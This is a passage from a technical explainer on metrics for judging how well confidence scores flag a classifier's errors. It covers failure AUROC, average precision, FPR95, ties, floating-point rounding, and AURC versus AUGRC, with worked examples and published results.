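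A general formula for this ceiling appears in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025). If $p$ is the classifier's accuracy and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ belong to two inputs drawn independently, then

$$\text{best failure AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\eta - \eta'|}{4p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.7. Two random inputs come from different groups half the time, and their probabilities then differ by 0.4, so the average difference is 0.2. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.2/0.84, which is again 0.738. If every input has the same chance of a correct prediction, the ceiling is 0.5, because no ranking can do better than chance. The ceiling reaches 1 only if each input's prediction is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

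Calibration does not affect this measure. In the two-group example, scores of 0.2 for easy inputs and 0.1 for hard ones are badly calibrated, but they give the same 0.738 as scores of 0.9 and 0.5.

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC of 70% to 80% is "fair". In the example, even the best possible confidence score rates only "fair", so a modest failure AUROC doesn't prove that the score is poor. Researchers rarely know $\eta$ on real data, so they can compare scores but usually can't tell how close any of them is to the best possible AUROC.

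When the input fully determines the true class, the ceiling is 1 in principle, but reaching it would be as hard as the original task. With only two classes, a perfect confidence score would make any classifier perfect, because the user could swap the label of every prediction that the score marks as a failure.

### Average precision

The failure AUROC ignores how rare failures are. That matters to someone who reviews low-scoring predictions by hand, because the rarer failures are, the more correct predictions the reviewer has to read to find one. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected items that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive items that the selection includes. Researchers commonly approximate this area with average precision, which avoids the problem of how to interpolate between points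 on the curve:

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_t (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

Here $R_t$ and $P_t$ are the recall and precision at the $t$-th threshold. When no scores tie, the result is the average of the precision values at each positive item, going down the ranked list.

Average precision depends on which class is treated as positive. Take the predictions C C C W C C W C C W, ranked from highest to lowest score, where C is correct and W is wrong. With correct predictions as positives, the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6, 6/8 and 7/9, and their average is 0.880. With failures as positives, the ranking starts from the lowest score, so the precisions are 1, 2/4 and 3/7, and their average is 0.643. On a large test set with the same error rate, a random score would get roughly the share of positives, which is 0.7 for correct predictions and 0.3 for failures.

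For the ape-and-bear photographs, average precision is 0.860 with correct predictions as positives and 0.681 with failures as positives. The ordering C C C W C C W C C W has the same failure AUROC, but its average precision is higher with correct predictions as positives and lower with failures as positives. The two versions disagree because each gives most weight to the start of its own list. The photographs have a failure in third place, which lowers the first figure, but two of their three lowest scores belong to failures, which raises the second.

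The error rate also affects both versions of average precision. Suppose we replace each C in the ranking C C C W C C W C C W with ten correct predictions that have nearly equal scores. The ranking now has 70 correct predictions and three failures. The error rate falls from 30% to 4%, but the failure AUROC stays at 0.714. Average precision rises from 0.880 to 0.984 with correct predictions as positives, and falls from 0.643 to 0.387 with failures as positives.

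Zhu and colleagues report both versions for the softmax response of one type of network on CIFAR-10. It scores 99.16 out of 100 with correct predictions as positives and 43.66 with failures as positives, although the predictions and confidence scores are the same. A reader who saw only one of these figures could think the softmax response is nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which. Its failure AUROC is 90.76.

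Each figure is best judged against the value a random score would get, which Hendrycks and Gimpel report beside their own. The table gives their results for the softmax response in percent, with the random values in brackets. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Images | Error rate | Failure AUROC | Precision-recall area, correct as positives | Precision-recall area, failures as positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
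| MNIST | 1.69 | 97 (50) | 100 (98) | 48 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 93 (50) | 100 (95) | 43 (5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 (50) | 96 (79) | 62 (21) |

CIFAR-100 has the lowest failure AUROC but the highest area under the precision-recall curve with failures as positives, mostly because it has more errors. Its area of 62 is only about three times the random value, while the area of 48 on MNIST is 28 times the random value.

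Jaeger and colleagues describe an extreme case of this effect, in which average precision with failures as positives is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes. The metric can therefore mislead when the classifiers or test sets differ, though one can still use it to compare two scores on the same predictions. The failure AUROC doesn't change with the number of failures alone, but it depends on which predictions the classifier gets wrong.

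### False positive rate at 95% true positive rate

Another common metric, usually abbreviated FPR95, is the share of failures that pass the threshold at which 95% of correct predictions pass. Lower values are better, and a random score gets about 95%.

For the softmax response on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 45.01%. Suppose a classifier with that value makes 10,000 predictions, of which 500 are wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions rejects the other 475, along with 275 of the failures. The remaining 225 pass as silent failures. On CIFAR-100, they report 66.02%, so about two thirds of the failures would pass.

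FPR95 is coarse on small test sets. The ranking C C C W C C W C C W contains seven correct predictions, and accepting six of them gives a true positive rate of only 86%. Reaching 95% therefore requires accepting all seven, which lowers the threshold to ninth place. Two of the three failures are then accepted as well, so FPR95 is 67%.

Unlike average precision, FPR95 doesn't directly depend on the error rate. But it measures separation only at the threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of correct predictions, so it is of little use to someone willing to reject 20% of them.

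The result also changes if failures are the positive class. The threshold must then reject at least 95% of the failures, and the metric is the share of correct predictions that it also rejects. For the ten predictions, rejecting all three failures means rejecting everything from fourth place down, including four of the seven correct predictions, so the value is 57% instead of 67%.

Research on out-of-distribution detection uses the same name for a different quantity. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports both quantities, using out-of-distribution images as the negatives in one test and misclassified images in the other. The earlier figures from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* are for out-of-distribution images, so they aren't comparable with the 45.01% above.

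### Too few failures

A test set with 20 failures and 180 correct predictions contains 3,600 pairs of one failure and one correct prediction. Each failure appears in 180 of those pairs, so one unusual failure can noticeably change the result.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which describes how much the failure AUROC would typically vary between test sets of the same size. With $A$ for the failure AUROC,

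$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_W-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_C-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_W\,n_C}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random failures both score below one random correct prediction, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random failure scores below two random correct predictions. A researcher can estimate both from the data. Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut, based on an assumed shape for the distributions of scores:

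$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

The shortcut gives these standard errors for a failure AUROC of 0.85:

| Failures | Correct predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.017 |

With 20 failures and 180 correct predictions, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.96, which is too wide to tell a mediocre score from an excellent one. Adding 1,800 correct predictions hardly narrows it, but having ten times as many failures cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. This makes accurate classifiers hard to test, because at an error rate of 1%, a researcher needs about 20,000 labelled predictions to collect 200 failures.

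The shortcut is only a rough guide when the groups differ in size. Swapping the roles of failures and correct predictions in the first row of the table gives 0.034 instead of 0.055. Estimating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the data avoids this problem, and so does the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new set of predictions from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the metric, repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. The bootstrap also works for average precision and FPR95, though no method can make up for a test set with only a few failures.

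In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used a bootstrap to test whether extra training had improved the confidence that a language model states with its answers. They compared results on the same test questions before and after training. The failure AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rose by 0.17 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.20), while its accuracy barely changed.

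An interval measures only the variation that comes from what the researcher resamples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) generated ten answers to each question and repeatedly drew from that pool. For stated confidence with a single answer, the failure AUROC was 78.7 ± 1.0 on 1,351 mathematics questions and 66.4 ± 7.6 on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. These spreads show how much the result varies when the models answer the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with a different set of questions, so the full uncertainty for the AIME problems is larger than 7.6 points.

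Comparing two scores takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 cases from each group for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true areas of 0.825 and 0.90. This assumes a separate test set for each score. Testing both scores on the same predictions takes less data, and the researcher can then bootstrap the difference directly.

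### Ties

Tied scores don't show which prediction is more likely to be right, so each tied pair counts as one half. This rule can have a large effect when scores are coarse. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs, and 310 of them tie. The area is 0.893 with half credit for ties, but it would be 0.841 with no credit and 0.946 with full credit.

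Published definitions don't always make clear how to count ties. One formula in the paper by Clémençon and colleagues uses "greater than or equal to", which gives ties full credit. This makes no difference if scores never tie, but a confidence score that is 0.9 for every prediction would get 1.0 by that formula, when it should get 0.5.

A similar error can arise in code that sorts predictions and treats the sorted list as a strict ranking. If tied predictions keep their order from the data file and the correct ones come first, a constant score again looks perfect. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by moving the threshold only between distinct values of the score. Tied predictions then cross the threshold together and produce a sloping line on the ROC curve, and the area under that line gives each tied pair half credit.

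Language models often produce tied confidence scores. Steyvers and colleagues found that before the extra training, the models' stated confidences clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Del and colleagues also tested self-consistency, which is measured by sampling several answers to a question and counting how many match the most common one. With two samples, this score has only two possible values, because the answers either match or differ. On the 1,351 mathematics questions, its failure AUROC was 66.1 with two samples and 77.6 with eight. Fewer ties don't explain the whole rise, because more samples also add information about the model's uncertainty.

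FPR95 can be misleading when a score takes only a few values. Suppose the score is whether two sampled answers match, and they match for 80% of the correct predictions. A threshold that requires a match accepts only that 80%, so the only way to accept 95% is to accept every prediction, including all the failures. FPR95 is then 100%, even if requiring a match would reject many of the failures.

### Rounding

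Ties can also appear in scores that should have none. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, and the softmax response of a confident classifier can be so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, the softmax response depends only on the gap $d$ between the logits:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of 18 gives a value about 0.000000015 below 1, and a gap of 30 gives a value even closer to 1. In the usual 32-bit format, both round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Values round to 1 at gaps above about 8 in 16-bit numbers, 17 in 32-bit numbers and 37 in 64-bit numbers.

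Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when the softmax response ranked predictions noticeably worse after they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. Going back to 32 bits did not fully solve it. They measured the effect on a convolutional network, an older design for image recognition, and on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows some of their results in percent. BREEDS is a set of ImageNet photographs, SVHN contains house numbers, and iWildCam contains pictures from wildlife cameras.

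| Classifier and images | Accuracy | Rounding errors at 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 16 bits | Failure AUROC, 32 bits | Failure AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.76 | 81.79 | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 97.92 | 52.59 | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
| Transformer, SVHN | 97.30 | 47.17 | 68.75 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| Transformer, iWildCam | 62.12 | 14.91 | 75.97 | 80.35 | 80.38 |
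| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 94.35 | 1.465 | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |

On CIFAR-10, the transformer's failure AUROC is 94.90 at 64 bits and 85.85 at 32 bits, with the same classifier and the same images. A correctly ordered pair that becomes a tie still counts as half a pair, so a nine-point drop means that at least 18% of all pairs became ties. The drop is too large to be sampling error. An accuracy of 98.76% on 10,000 test images leaves 124 failures, for which Hanley and McNeil's shortcut gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

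The error can also reverse a comparison. At 32 bits, the softmax response seems to separate failures much better for the convolutional network than for the transformer on CIFAR-10, by 93.73 to 85.85. At 64 bits, the transformer leads by 1.2 points, which is too small a difference to mean much with 124 failures.

Rounding distorts the failure AUROC most when a classifier is very confident, as accurate ones tend to be, and some of its failures are among the rounded predictions. On iWildCam, where the transformer is much less accurate, rounding at 32 bits affects 15% of predictions but hardly changes the failure AUROC.

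Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax. Converting afterwards doesn't help, because the values that rounded to 1 have already lost their order. Their alternative is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number before softmax. If that number is above 1, this keeps the softmax response further from 1.

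## Measuring separation and accuracy together

A system avoids a silent failure if the classifier predicts correctly or the confidence score flags the mistake. Failure AUROC measures only how well the score separates mistakes from correct predictions, so when two systems make different predictions, the one that is worse at avoiding silent failures can have the higher failure AUROC.

### Scores that create their own test sets

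Some confidence scores require a change to the classifier. Deep Gamblers, for example, alters the training loss so that the network also learns a score for when to abstain. Jaeger and colleagues object that each such score is in effect evaluated on its own test set, because the altered network misclassifies different images.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, constructed a test case in which they knew in advance which system was worse. They trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10 and scored the confidence of its predictions for 10,000 test images. To create the worse system, they counted the correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, without changing any score. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better.

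| Correct predictions changed to failures | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Precision-recall area, failures as positives | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

No threshold gives the altered network a lower error rate than the original, yet its failure AUROC rises with every row. The same happens with the earlier ordering of ten predictions, C C C W C C W C C W. The correct prediction in ninth place lowers the failure AUROC because it scores below two failures. If that prediction becomes a failure, it scores below all the remaining correct ones, so the failure AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.833 even though accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Ding and colleagues warn that such comparisons encourage researchers to give up accuracy when they design confidence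 scores.

Reporting accuracy next to the failure AUROC exposes the problem, but it doesn't show which system is better when each leads on one figure. For example, one system might have 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80, and another 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90. AUGRC, a metric that builds on the risk-coverage curve, measures the rate of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It is 23 per 1,000 predictions for the first system and 36 for the second. The second system lets more failures through, even though it separates them better, because its classifier makes twice as many.

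### The risk-coverage curve and its area

To draw a risk-coverage curve, sort the predictions from the highest score to the lowest and accept them one at a time. After $k$ of $N$ predictions, coverage is $k/N$, and selective risk is the number of failures accepted so far divided by $k$. The ordering C C C W C C W C C W gives these points:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
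|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The curve jumps at each failure, falls as more correct predictions come in, and ends at the classifier's overall error rate. AURC is the area under it, which on a test set is the average selective risk over all the coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{10}\left(0+0+0+\frac14+\frac15+\frac16+\frac27+\frac28+\frac29+\frac{3}{10}\right) \approx 0.167.$$

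If the ninth prediction becomes a failure, AURC gets worse, rising to 0.189. It also gets worse from the top to the bottom of Ding and colleagues' table. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric for failure detection because it combines accuracy and separation in one number without requiring anyone to choose how to weight them.

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about models of different sizes. Ding and colleagues varied the depth of one kind of network and the width of another on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the networks grew, the precision-recall area with failures as positives fell, suggesting worse separation, but AURC improved. Neither trend shows whether the larger networks rank their predictions better, because higher accuracy by itself tends to lower this precision-recall area and improve AURC.

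### The lowest possible AURC

A perfect score accepts every correct prediction before any failure. If the error rate is $r$, selective risk stays at 0 up to a coverage of $1-r$. At a higher coverage $c$, the accepted predictions include all the correct ones, which make up a share $(1-r)/c$ of them. The rest are failures, so the area is

$$\int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

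This minimum is 0.005 at an error rate of 10% and 0.050 at 30%. A random score has an expected selective risk of $r$ at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also $r$.

The formula assumes a large test set. With only ten predictions and three failures, the best ordering puts the seven correct predictions first and has an AURC of 0.065. AURC values from very small test sets therefore cannot be compared directly with values from large ones.

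Excess AURC subtracts the minimum from the measured value, in the hope of removing the effect of accuracy. For the ordering C C C W C C W C C W, it is 0.167 − 0.065, or about 0.103 before rounding. The subtraction doesn't fully work. A random score has an excess AURC of

$$-(1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

which is 0.095 at an error rate of 10% and 0.250 at 30%, although the score is equally useless in both cases. Excess AURC also fails as a joint measure of accuracy and separation. Any perfect score gets an excess of zero, whether the classifier is right 99% of the time or 60%. Ding and colleagues criticise it for ignoring differences in accuracy, while Traub and colleagues criticise it for still depending on accuracy, and both criticisms have some force.

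Normalised AURC also divides by the distance between a random score and a perfect one:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

A perfect score gets 0 and a random score gets 1, whatever the error rate. The example ordering gets 0.44.

Normalising matters most when the model is often wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of its fragments. The main model ranks candidate molecules and put the right one first for only 13% of the test spectra. At that accuracy, a perfect confidence score would have an AURC of about 0.60, by the formula for the minimum, and a random one would have 0.87. A raw value of 0.70 would therefore be closer to perfect than to random,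 though it would look very poor to a reader used to image classifiers. For this reason, the paper reports the normalised AURC. The best confidence score for this task, which measures uncertainty about the ranking of the candidates, reached 0.35. Scores that measure uncertainty about individual features of the molecule stayed above 0.9, which is close to random.

### When the ROC and risk-coverage curves agree

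Ding and colleagues state as a theorem that, if two systems have the same accuracy, one system's ROC curve dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. An ROC curve dominates another if its true positive rate is at least as high at every false positive rate. A risk-coverage curve dominates another if its selective risk is at least as low at every coverage.

To see why, write $p$ for the shared accuracy. The system accepts a share TPR of its correct predictions and a share FPR of its failures, so

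$$\text{coverage} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

On the ROC plot, the points where a system accepts 60% of its predictions lie on a line that slopes down to the right. A higher ROC curve meets this line further up and to the left, where the accepted predictions include more correct ones and fewer failures. The system with the higher curve therefore has lower selective risk at 60% coverage, and the same reasoning holds at every other coverage. Conversely, a system with lower selective risk at every coverage has the higher ROC curve.

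Failure AUROC and AURC can therefore rank two equally accurate systems differently only if their risk-coverage curves cross, meaning that each system is better at some coverages. Any single-number summary then depends on how much weight it gives each coverage, and the dispute over AURC is largely about how to choose those weights.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues calculated how much a single failure adds to AURC. A failure at rank $t$ raises selective risk by $1/k$ at every step $k$ from $t$ onwards, so its total contribution is

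$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten predictions, a failure adds 0.293 in first place, 0.193 in second, 0.110 in fourth and 0.010 in last. A failure in first place adds about 29 times as much as one in last place.

These weights can produce surprising comparisons. The last column of the table gives AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues propose instead of AURC. Lower is better for both metrics.

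| Ordering | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C W C C W C C W | 70% | 0.714 | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| C W C C C C C C W W | 70% | 0.714 | 0.224 | 0.105 |
| C C C C W W C C W C | 70% | 0.667 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| C C C C W W W C W C | 60% | 0.708 | 0.218 | 0.150 |

The first two orderings have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but the AURC of C W C C C C C C W W is a third higher than the other's. The failure in second place contributes 0.193 of its 0.224 AURC. C C C C W W C C W C has a lower failure AUROC than C W C C C C C C W W but a better AURC, 0.170. C C C C W W W C W C also has a slightly better AURC than C W C C C C C C W W, although its accuracy and failure AUROC are both lower.

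Traub and colleagues constructed a similar example with 20 predictions. They require a metric to be monotonic, meaning it should improve whenever accuracy or separation improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this requirement. Normalising it doesn't help, because at a fixed accuracy the normalised value is a rescaled AURC. The first two orderings have normalised values of 0.44 and 0.68, even though their failure AUROC is equal.

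### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk. The error rate among accepted predictions is useful for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. A developer who evaluates the system before any case arrives also has to consider the cases it will reject. They therefore propose generalized risk, the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. It has the same numerator as selective risk but always divides by $N$, so

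$$\text{generalized risk} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

For the ordering C C C W C C W C C W, generalized risk is 0 for the first three coverages, 0.1 for the next three, 0.2 for the next three and 0.3 at full coverage. It never falls as coverage grows, because accepting more correct predictions doesn't remove a failure already accepted.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. In the example, joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.105. If every coverage is equally likely, an average of 10.5% of all predictions are therefore silent failures.

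The area has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and failure AUROC. A failure adds $1/N$ to generalized risk from its own rank onwards. With straight lines between the points, a failure at rank $t$ adds

$$\frac{N - t + \tfrac12}{N^2}$$

to the area. Here $N-t$ is the number of predictions ranked below the failure. Adding up these numbers over all the failures counts every pair in which a failure ranks above a correct prediction, and also counts every pair of failures once. With $n_C$ correct predictions, $n_W$ failures and no ties, this gives

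$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[(1-\text{AUROC})\,n_C n_W + \frac{n_W(n_W-1)}{2} + \frac{n_W}{2}\right].$$

The last two terms add up to $n_W^2/2$. Writing acc for the accuracy $n_C/N$ gives the formula of Traub and colleagues:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

For the two systems with accuracies of 90% and 80%, the formula gives

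$$0.20 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 = 0.023, \qquad 0.10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.2^2 = 0.036.$$

The first term penalizes ranking failures above correct predictions. The second penalizes the failures themselves, and it remains even if the confidence score separates them perfectly from correct predictions, because the system still accepts them as coverage approaches 100%. For the system with 80% accuracy, this second term is 0.020, almost as much as the other system's whole AUGRC.

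AUGRC is also half the probability that two predictions drawn at random are either both failures or a failure ranked above a correct prediction. The first case has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, and the second has probability $2(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the whole probability, but their formula gives half of it. An AUGRC of 0.023 therefore corresponds to a probability of 4.6%.

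AUGRC always improves when accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. A random confidence score has an AUGRC equal to half the error rate, and a perfect one has an AUGRC equal to half the square of the error rate. At a fixed accuracy, AUGRC depends only on failure AUROC, so the two metrics rank confidence scores for the same predictions identically, and AUGRC adds information only when accuracy differs.

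The formula also fixes how much accuracy counts relative to separation. At 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80, a one-point gain in accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as a 2.9-point gain in failure AUROC. At 99% accuracy and the same failure AUROC, a one-point gain in accuracy has the effect of about 21 points of failure AUROC, because it would eliminate every failure. A ranking by AUGRC may therefore mostly reflect which classifier is more accurate, and readers need the accuracy and failure AUROC as well to tell whether it does.

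Combining accuracy and ranking doesn't guarantee a sensible metric. Traub and colleagues examine an earlier one called F1-AUC, which averages the F1 score over all coverages. With a perfect confidence score, it equals

$$2\,\text{acc}\left[1+\ln\!\left(\frac14\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{acc}}\right)\right)\right].$$

Higher values are meant to be better, but this expression peaks at 0.71, when accuracy is about 56%. A classifier that never makes a mistake scores only 0.61.

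### How much the choice changes real rankings

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, ranking them once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. To check for sampling noise, they repeated the ranking on 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. The rankings were stable under each metric, so they attribute the differences to the metrics.

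Even a stable change in rank can reflect a difference too small to matter. On BREEDS, the entropy of class probabilities averaged over dropout passes ranked fourth by AURC but ninth by AUGRC, while the softmax response rose from sixth to fourth. Their AUGRC scores were 0.00698 and 0.00686, a difference of about one silent failure per 10,000 predictions, averaged over all coverages.

Their CIFAR-10 case is more persuasive. They compared the same dropout entropy with the Deep Gamblers score. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and higher failure AUROC, but dropout entropy had the better AURC. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test images, and the four it was most confident about produced the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, at coverages up to about 27%. Those four images and the confident failures under dropout entropy were either highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A few doubtful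 labels can therefore strongly affect AURC.

Under the rank weights, a failure ranked first by confidence in a test set of 10,000 images adds about 0.00098 to AURC. The unaltered network of Ding and colleagues had an AURC of 0.00438, so one wrong label on its most confident prediction would raise AURC by 22%, while AUGRC would rise by only 0.0001.

### Why confident errors may deserve more weight

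The requirement that a metric be monotonic depends on how one measures separation. Traub and colleagues measure it by failure AUROC, which gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. AURC is monotonic in a more basic sense, since moving a failure below a correct prediction always lowers it, and so does correcting a failure without changing the order. The examples against AURC all involve curves that cross, where one system makes fewer high-confidence errors and the other makes fewer errors at lower confidence.

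At any single coverage, generalized risk and selective risk rank systems in the same order, since one is just the other multiplied by coverage. They differ only when averaged over coverages. With $R(c)$ for the selective risk at coverage $c$,

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc.$$

AURC gives 10% coverage and 90% coverage equal weight, while AUGRC gives 10% coverage a ninth of the weight it gives 90% coverage. The better choice depends on how many predictions the user expects to accept.

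Two confidence scores can rank ten predictions, from most to least confident, as C C C W C C W C C W and C W C C C C C C W W, where C is a correct prediction and W is a failure. A user who accepts the top two or three predictions gets no failures from the first ordering and one from the second. A user who accepts the top seven or eight gets two failures from the first and one from the second. AUGRC is the same for both orderings because these advantages cancel out. AURC is lower, and therefore better, for the first ordering, which suits the more selective user.

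A chemist who has thousands of spectra and wants 100 reliable identifications is a selective user of this kind. She cares about the share of wrong answers among those 100 and can leave the other spectra unidentified. A hospital, by contrast, has to handle every scan it receives. If its system accepts most scans, the number of missed errors per day is proportional to generalized risk, and a metric dominated by the few most confident predictions would mislead the hospital.

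If you know the likely range of coverage, you don't need to average over all coverages. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over the relevant range only, and Jaeger and colleagues also accept that some uses call for a specific range of coverages or a single point on the curve.

### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

The AURC of a test set estimates the AURC of the whole population of inputs. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived this population value in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If $G$ is the share of the population that scores no higher than a given prediction, the population AURC is the average error with each failure weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$. For AUGRC, the weight is $G$.

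| Share of predictions scoring no higher than the failure | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in AURC | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Weight in AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two metrics give low-scoring failures almost the same weight and differ mainly on high-scoring ones. The AURC weights average 1 over all predictions, so AURC is the error rate with more weight on failures among the top 37% of predictions and less on the others. The weights also reproduce the minimum AURC. A perfect score puts all failures in the lowest share $r$ of the ranking, and integrating $-\ln(1-G)$ from 0 to $r$ gives $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$.

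A test set shows only a prediction's rank within the sample, so the researcher has to estimate its weight. Zhou and colleagues analyse two estimators. Number the $n$ predictions from the lowest score to the highest and call a prediction's position $i$. The usual calculation of AURC gives it the weight

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-i+1}.$$

The alternative is $-\ln\left(1-\frac{i}{n+1}\right)$, which is always smaller. For the ordering C C C W C C W C C W, the usual estimate is 0.167 and the alternative is 0.156. Both are biased in general but approach the true value as the test set grows. Either one takes little more computation than sorting the scores.

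Zhou and colleagues also want to use AURC as a training loss. They argue that there is no need to substitute a lower bound on AURC, which earlier work had proposed because it seemed easier to optimise. These results suggest that researchers can estimate and optimise AURC, but they don't show whether its weights suit a particular use. With the usual estimator, the weight of the top prediction keeps growing as the test set grows.

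### Errors with unequal costs

The calculations so far count all failures equally. Suppose two language models answer the same questions with the same confidence scores, and their failures fall at the same ranks. One model's most confident failure is on a practice algebra problem, and the other's is on the dose of a drug. The second model is far more dangerous, but both have the same accuracy, failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC.

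*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical analysis showing that its own metric, UtilityAUC, can distinguish models in cases where accuracy and AURC fall short. The benchmark has 15,000 questions. A model should answer half of them and refuse the other half, for example because the question rests on a false premise. Each question has its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model combined these choices into penalties ranging from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2.

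UtilityAUC gives 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal and subtracts a penalty set for each question when the answer is wrong. An unnecessary refusal loses 2 points in the main tests. The metric keeps the responses with the highest confidence scores, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the points over all coverages. A response's weight declines linearly with its rank, as in AUGRC. The result is rescaled so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1.

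Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its UtilityAUC was lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.82. This comparison is weak evidence about confidence scores because the main test used only whether each model answered or refused as its score. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions that the models should have refused, since Gemini refused 92% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol only 62%. In a smaller test with five models, replacing the answer-or-refuse score with the model's stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

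The costs are also uncertain. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ordering had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ordering. The two orderings are broadly similar but would often differ on individual questions.

AURC and AUGRC can also account for the severity of failures if a researcher replaces each failure label with a measure of how severe the failure is. Traub and colleagues warn that AURC's heavy weights may then cause more trouble, because a single severe and confident failure could dominate the result.

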